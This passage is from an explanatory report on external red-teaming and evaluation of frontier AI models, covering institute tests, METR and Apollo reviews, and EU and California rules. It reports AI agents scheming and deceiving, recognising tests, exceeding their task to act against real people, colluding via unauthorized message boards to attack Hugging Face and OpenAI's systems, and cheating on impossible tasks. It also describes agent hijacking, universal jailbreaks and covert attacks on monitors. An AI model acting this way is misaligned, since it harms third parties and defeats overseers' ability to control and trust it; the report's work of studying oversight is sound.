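Competitions use simulated workplaces, but in 2025 the institutes also attacked real products, and the products' developers described some of the results that September. OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. A skilled attacker who combined them with agent hijacking could have controlled the computer the agent was working on and impersonated the user on websites the user had logged in to. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day.

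One program in the Pentagon's records, by contrast, had left 19 of 20 known flaws open. OpenAI had the advantage of running its product on its own computers, so it could repair every customer's copy at once. It also helped that part of the problem was a definite fault in ordinary software. Repairing that fault closed this route to the user's accounts, but the agent still tended to follow instructions in what it read, so an attacker could look for another route.

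According to Anthropic, the institutes attacked the filters that are supposed to stop its models from helping to make weapons, and found a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. Anthropic said it restructured its safeguards instead of just blocking that one method. Both accounts come from the companies, which could choose which findings to make public, and readers cannot tell from them how many other findings went unfixed. Still, they are among the clearest examples of an outside red team's findings changing a product.

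AISI measures progress against jailbreaks by how long its red teamers take to find one. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, a roughly 40-fold improvement. Every system AISI tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass.

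The time a red team needs to break the safeguards is in some ways a better measure than its success rate, because it indicates how much effort an attack takes. It would also work in a requirement, for instance that an experienced team must need at least 40 hours. But it depends on the team. Red teamers get faster with practice, which would hide some of a developer's progress, and a new team might take longer for reasons unrelated to the safeguards. As in the Pentagon's cyber tests, a few extra hours also matter little to an adversary with months to spare. And once one patient attacker has found a universal jailbreak, everyone else can copy it.

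### Agents that notice the test, or leave it

All these tests rely on an agent behaving the same way in a test as in use. But a model that recognizes a scenario may behave better than it would with real users, especially under a fixed test plan, which repeats its scenarios. Monitoring agents in use could catch some of what the tests missed, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that pre-release tests show several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

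More realistic tests are harder for a model to recognize as tests, but they can be dangerous. In one of AISI's 2026 tests of hacking ability, the testers gave AI agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI reported the incident in August and paused its riskiest hacking tests. By October 1, it had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, reassessed how it designs them, and was able to resume most of its work.

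The Pentagon's cyber red teams have long had rules for this kind of problem, since they also work on networks that other people depend on. These rules mostly restrain the attackers, who are people and know what they have agreed to. In AISI's test, however, the attackers were the AI agents being tested. Anyone planning a test of capable agents therefore has to specify what the agents can reach if they ignore their instructions, and who will stop the test.

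### Public money, private access

Governments fund both institutes, so neither depends on a developer for its budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the US center is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's allocation. Joint projects are less clearly independent. AI companies helped sponsor the 2025 competition in which contestants attacked those companies' models, although the models' many failures suggest that the sponsorship didn't make the test lenient.

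The institutes have considerable freedom to choose what they test for. When the company Scale AI asked the US center which national security subject to start with, the center chose chemistry. The result, released in October 2026, was DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. FedScoop reports that Scale withheld the data so that no model would have seen it before. Scale found that models usually answered a question even when they identified it as potentially dangerous.

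Once a product is on sale, an institute can attack it as any customer could. Before release, the developer decides whether to provide the model, how long testers will have, and whether they get a version without safeguards. Unless a law requires access, a company unhappy with its treatment could cooperate less next time. This gives institutes a reason to be tactful, even though companies don't pay their staff.

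The developer also receives the findings, which it needs to fix the problems. In the US, evaluators from other agencies can take part and give feedback through a task force on AI and national security that CAISI convenes, so people outside the company also see the findings, which is a safeguard. The public has had less access to them. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relays a June report that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

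The center's independence from the government of the day is also in doubt. ABC News reports that the center hired and fired a director within days in April 2026, the next one resigned after a few months, and the center has had no permanent head since. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, describes a plan to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

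Critics worry that officials might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Supporters reply that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money, which it needs. There is no public evidence so far that anyone has changed a finding. But the center also helps the government follow the international competition in AI, and it has reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek are easier to hijack than leading American ones. That may well be correct, but readers abroad would have more reason to believe it if the center were still publishing its results on American models too.

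The government has also kept secret what it asks of developers. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In a letter from Cairncross's office, the administration later refused to hand over key documents about the framework, The Information reported. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the framework calls for hijacking tests, how many attempts an attacker gets in them, or what result would count as a pass.

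## Outside red teams at AI companies and the laws on them

AI companies also invite private testers to attack their models. These testers usually depend on the companies more than the government institutes do. The company, which is the program in this case, picks the testers, decides how much time and access they get, often pays them, and may review what they publish. Some testers are individual experts who spend a few days on a model. Others work for organizations such as METR, a nonprofit that assesses the dangers of advanced AI, Apollo Research, which looks for models that deceive the people in charge of them, or Irregular, a commercial security company.

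These organizations also review companies' arguments that a model is safe and sometimes investigate incidents. This isn't strictly red teaming, but METR has published the terms of such work in unusual detail, and a red team has to accept much the same terms.

### How OpenAI turned findings into tests

OpenAI has used external red teams for its major releases since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the process as of November 2024. OpenAI's staff generally made the first decisions about what to test, because they had seen the early results. They recruited people with the right expertise, gave them a version of the model and told them how to record what they found. The red teamers could then suggest other areas to examine.

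Which version a red team tests depends partly on timing. Findings about an early version may be out of date by release, but if the red team waits for the finished product, the public will already be using it.

After the testing, OpenAI's staff checked each example against the company's policies. If no policy covered it, they had to decide whether to write one or change how they wanted the model to behave. A finding could become a requirement at this step, and OpenAI made the decision alone.

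OpenAI turned red teamers' findings about its image generator, DALL-E 3, into a test. Red teamers with open-ended instructions found gaps in the safeguards against misleading, sexually explicit and self-harm images. OpenAI then had its language model GPT-4 write many more requests modeled on some of theirs. A language model prepared users' requests before they reached DALL-E 3, and OpenAI used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether this model refused or adequately rewrote every request that broke the rules. The company could easily repeat the test on later versions.

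Like any collection of old attacks, this test can miss new ones. It also uses GPT-4 both to write the requests and to judge the responses, so if GPT-4 didn't classify some kind of request as harmful, it might neither write examples of it nor flag a response that complied with one.

Ahmad and colleagues describe two other cases in which findings led to changes. Red teamers got past DALL-E 2's defenses against sexually explicit images, and OpenAI strengthened those defenses before release. Other red teamers noticed that GPT-4o, which can hold spoken conversations, sometimes imitated the user's voice. OpenAI added safeguards and a test that detects when the model departs from its preset voices.

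OpenAI selected all of these examples, and the paper doesn't report how many findings led to no changes. It acknowledges that red teaming needs "externally specified thresholds" and some way to hold companies accountable for the risks it uncovers, but in 2024 OpenAI was still setting its own thresholds.

### Warnings and short deadlines

In May 2025, Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4*, the safety report published with the two models, included findings from an outside tester, Apollo Research. Apollo found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying it, even inside the company. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version, in which it believed it had largely fixed the problem.

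This is one of the clearest public cases of an outside warning before a release, but it is hard to tell how much difference the warning made. Anthropic's own staff had noticed similar behavior, so they might have made the same repairs without Apollo. Apollo's published results cover only the early version, so the evidence that the repairs worked comes from Anthropic.

Apollo had much less to report on Claude Opus 4.6. According to that model's system card, Apollo received an early version less than two weeks before the release in February 2026. The model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo concluded that it couldn't learn much about the model's behavior without new experiments, which would take considerable time, and declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic wrote that readers should not treat Apollo's work as evidence either way.

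That was honest, but any requirement for outside testing should specify what happens when an evaluator reaches no conclusion. Otherwise, a company can satisfy the requirement by giving the evaluator too little time.

Longer visits can be more productive. METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. He found several new vulnerabilities, none of which severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published report on the risk of sabotage. Anthropic has fixed some of them, including one within a day. The researcher also left behind a small set of test questions and recordings of covert attacks, which METR expected would help Anthropic improve its monitoring.

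Outside reviewers can also change what a company publishes. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its models were used internally, which METR considered too small and poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no." METR expected the company to correct the public version, so it published one review of the original report and another that anticipated the changes. Readers of only the second review would not have learned what was wrong with the original report.

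METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published that November, concerned a later report. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July. Such a threshold works much like a requirement, but the company that must meet it also wrote it. The company also decides whether a model has crossed it, so METR can disagree publicly but can't overrule the decision.

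### What evaluators may publish

METR has gained more control over its reports since 2025. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models for a joint assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that the companies could redact confidential information but had no right to approve the report.

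The companies had other protections. Any of them could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its confidential information. Four companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether any others withdrew. METR disclosed a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly support and that had little bearing on the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

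METR attributes some of these choices to its need for good relationships with the companies. It stands by its conclusions, and an evaluator that admits to this pressure is easier to trust than one that denies it. But the public can't know how the report would have read if METR hadn't needed the companies to invite it back.

Giving outside assessors more access can also leave the public less able to check their evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive confidential data on how much AI was speeding up its research. It then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could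 and couldn't discuss.

Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a competitor would want to know exactly what had sped up the research. But readers have to rely on METR's judgment of how well the evidence supports the conclusions. A second evaluator could examine the same evidence under the same confidentiality terms and publish only whether it agreed, which would give readers a check on that judgment without revealing any secrets.

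### Six days at OpenAI

The terms of an investigation at OpenAI are public in even more detail. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited METR to investigate the agents' behavior, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on August 26.

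The Decoder reported that, shortly before the investigation, METR had proposed that companies log incidents in which agents defy their developers' intentions and have the most serious ones investigated in depth. The agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions. Six resembled ones METR had suggested, and OpenAI added the seventh, whether the exercises themselves had contributed to the misbehavior. That question was fair because many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had accidentally received impossible tasks.

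OpenAI also set the dates that the investigation covered. Its agents had used unauthorized message boards in training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after July 13, but the investigation covered neither. It also didn't cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or its plans for repairs, so METR could explain what the agents had done but not whether OpenAI had responded well.

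METR is funded by donations and took no fee, in line with its policy of not accepting payment for assessments. It does accept free use of companies' models, and in this case it used about $400,000 worth in six days because the records were far too long for its staff to read. However, it had to rely mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered some of the agents under investigation. METR warned that its AI assistants were often unreliable and hard to check.

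The visit was originally planned for two days. The investigators received about 285 records of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They noted the limits of this data in their draft reports, and OpenAI twice invited them back. On the last visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 records from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board, including some duplicates from the first batch. METR substantially revised its report after each return visit.

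METR also found a way to check whether the company had given it enough. It picked 100 messages at random from the message board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. From this, it estimated that the agents in its records were responsible for well over 95 percent of the board's relevant activity. A sample of 100 is large enough for such an estimate. If the records had covered only 97 percent of the messages, the chance of tracing all 100 would have been

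$$0.97^{100}=0.048.$$

The check would have missed communication elsewhere, and METR found some. But other evaluators could use the same method whenever a company chooses which records they see.

Some limits remained. METR couldn't question the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim quotations in the public one, so METR had to paraphrase others. METR also acknowledged that it knew while drafting that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

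OpenAI says the investigation partly informed its own report on the incident, but METR's work is not publicly known to have changed any requirement or test.

### The OpenAI dismissals

An outside evaluator needs people inside the company who can explain the data. METR spoke in some depth with nine researchers at OpenAI, and its technical contact was Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's safety team. About five weeks after the report appeared, OpenAI said it had parted ways with three employees for mishandling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The three were Korbak; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on OpenAI's investigation of the incident; and Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team.

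Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Wang says OpenAI accused her of getting into an executive's e-mail. She says the company had given her this access for recruiting, and that she had asked for it to be removed when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

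In a joint letter published on October 8, the three denied that they had acted improperly in their dealings with METR or leaked concerns about a new model to The Information. They feared that OpenAI might use the case to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

OpenAI disputes this account. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that the company said an investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident and has not disclosed the specific reasons.

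OpenAI dismissed the three, one of whom was METR's main technical contact, and cited their handling of information. It isn't clear what information, if any, they mishandled. Outsiders can't tell whether Korbak broke a reasonable rule or was punished for doing his job. If the rules for talking to METR were vague, both accounts could be partly true.

The dismissals may make the next evaluator's work harder, whichever side is right. An employee who has read about Korbak may answer only the questions a manager has approved, even if the company wants a thorough investigation. Companies and evaluators could reduce this problem by agreeing in writing on what staff may share and giving staff a copy. The agreement would protect employees who followed it and make a real breach easier to prove.

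### Rules in Europe, California and Washington

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, but lets them do this themselves. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025), which commits them to having independent outside evaluators test these models, with two exceptions.

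A company doesn't need outside evaluators for a particular risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risk is already considered acceptable. This avoids repeating expensive tests for minor updates, but the company makes the comparison itself. The company is also exempt if it looks early for qualified evaluators and can't appoint any. A public call lasting 20 business days is the code's example of an adequate search. If the search fails, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable.

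The second exception allows for the fact that few organizations can do this work, but it could let a company avoid outside evaluation by offering terms that evaluators won't accept. The code's requirement that evaluators get adequate time, access and information is meant to prevent this. Whether this works will depend on how closely the EU's AI Office examines the explanation a company must give for not using outside evaluators.

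California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to report how much outside evaluators were involved with each new frontier model. It does not require developers to hire outside evaluators. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that provision.

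SB 53 also protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities, or to colleagues with the power to act on them. Private evaluators such as METR are not on the list of protected recipients, so an employee who gives METR more information than the company has authorized would have trouble relying on this protection.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would have the government do the testing. Developers could not deploy their most advanced models without taking part in a testing program at the Energy Department.

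| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | Hawley–Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is outside testing required? | Yes, with two exceptions | No, only disclosure of how far the company used it | Yes |
| Who counts as independent? | Qualified evaluators outside the company, which appoints them | The law has no definition | The Energy Department, with help from outside assessors |
| Who pays? | Not fixed, so usually the company or the evaluator's donors | Not fixed | The government |
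| Who sees the results? | The AI Office gets any available reports, and the public gets a summary at most | The public gets the company's own account | The department, which would advise Congress on permanent rules |

Others want to make private evaluation mandatory. The advocacy group Secure AI Now argued for this in *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, citing METR's joint assessment of the four companies. Part of the dispute in 2026 has been over who would be allowed to evaluate. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not require evaluators to have a license, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

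Without licenses, a company could satisfy the law with an evaluator that was incompetent or eager to please. However, the field is small and its methods change quickly, so a license might exclude good newcomers or require outdated tests. Congress would also have to decide separately who pays the evaluator and who sees the report, which probably matter more for independence than licensing does.

### Making testers less dependent

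Legal protection for researchers is the cheapest of the proposed remedies. Companies' terms of use often forbid bypassing a model's safeguards, so researchers who do this to find weaknesses risk losing their accounts or being sued. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that companies promise not to punish good-faith research. One objection is that criminals could pose as researchers.

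The EU code addresses this concern by basing protection on what testers do rather than on who they say they are. Signatories promise not to retaliate against the outside evaluators they admit after a model's release, as long as the evaluators don't, for example, deliberately misuse private data or use their findings as threats. Signatories also can't delay publication for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases. This limit is stricter than the 90-day deadline suggested above for NIST's red-team exercises. But a safe harbor doesn't give anyone access to an unreleased model, and it wouldn't have helped Korbak, who was an employee.

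Accreditation would help ensure that evaluators are competent. The National Security Agency already certifies the Pentagon's cyber red teams, and a public body could do the same for AI evaluators. The main objections are that accreditation could shut out newcomers and that a government could withdraw it from an evaluator whose findings embarrassed it. The law could reduce both problems by requiring accreditation only for mandatory evaluations and allowing evaluators to appeal to a court. An accredited evaluator could still depend on the company it tests for its next contract, so who pays evaluators would also need to change.

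Companies could instead pay into a common fund, which would then pay the evaluators. The fund would also have to cover computing. If investigators made four visits a year to each of five companies and used as much computing each time as METR did at OpenAI, the bill at list prices would be

$$4\times5\times\$400{,}000=\$8\text{ million}.$$

That sum, which excludes salaries, is four-fifths of the annual allocation of the US government's own testing center. It is small for the largest AI companies but far more than most nonprofits can afford, so nonprofits find it hard to refuse free credits.

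With a shared fund, no single company could punish an evaluator for a particular report. Critics can still object that the industry would be paying its own inspectors, and that companies could lobby together for a smaller fund or a friendlier board. A law could reduce that risk by setting the contributions by formula and keeping the companies off the board.

The last proposal is for a third party to assign the evaluators, which would stop companies from shopping around. Suppose that a model has a serious weakness, and that each of five qualified evaluators would independently have a 70 percent chance of reporting it. If a third party picked one at random, the model would get a clean report 30 percent of the time. If the company privately hired all five and published only the most favorable report, the chance of a clean one would be

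$$1-0.7^5=0.83.$$

Real evaluators use similar methods and tend to miss the same things, so the gap would be smaller in practice. Without intending to deceive anyone, a company may keep inviting back the evaluator that caused the least trouble.

Experimental evidence supports combining assignment with pooled funding, though it comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment conducted with the state regulator. For one group of factories, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others repeat some of their measurements. The remaining factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Auditors under the new system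 were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution standard, and their factories reduced emissions.

The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Repeating a measurement is also easier for smoke than for red teaming, because two skilled, careful teams may find different weaknesses. But a second team can check whether it can reproduce a reported failure, and can test the same model for a few days when the first team reports nothing. Those checks would be a reasonable substitute for the repeated measurements in Gujarat.

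AI companies would probably object most strongly to letting outsiders see their secrets. An assigned evaluator might have poor security or ties to a competitor, and a leak could do more damage than a biased report. METR (2026) describes precautions an evaluator can take, including regular reviews of who has access and at least one security audit a year. The assigning body could require similar precautions of every evaluator on its list and let a company reject an evaluator for a stated conflict of interest. It could also publish how often each company rejects evaluators, to discourage abuse.
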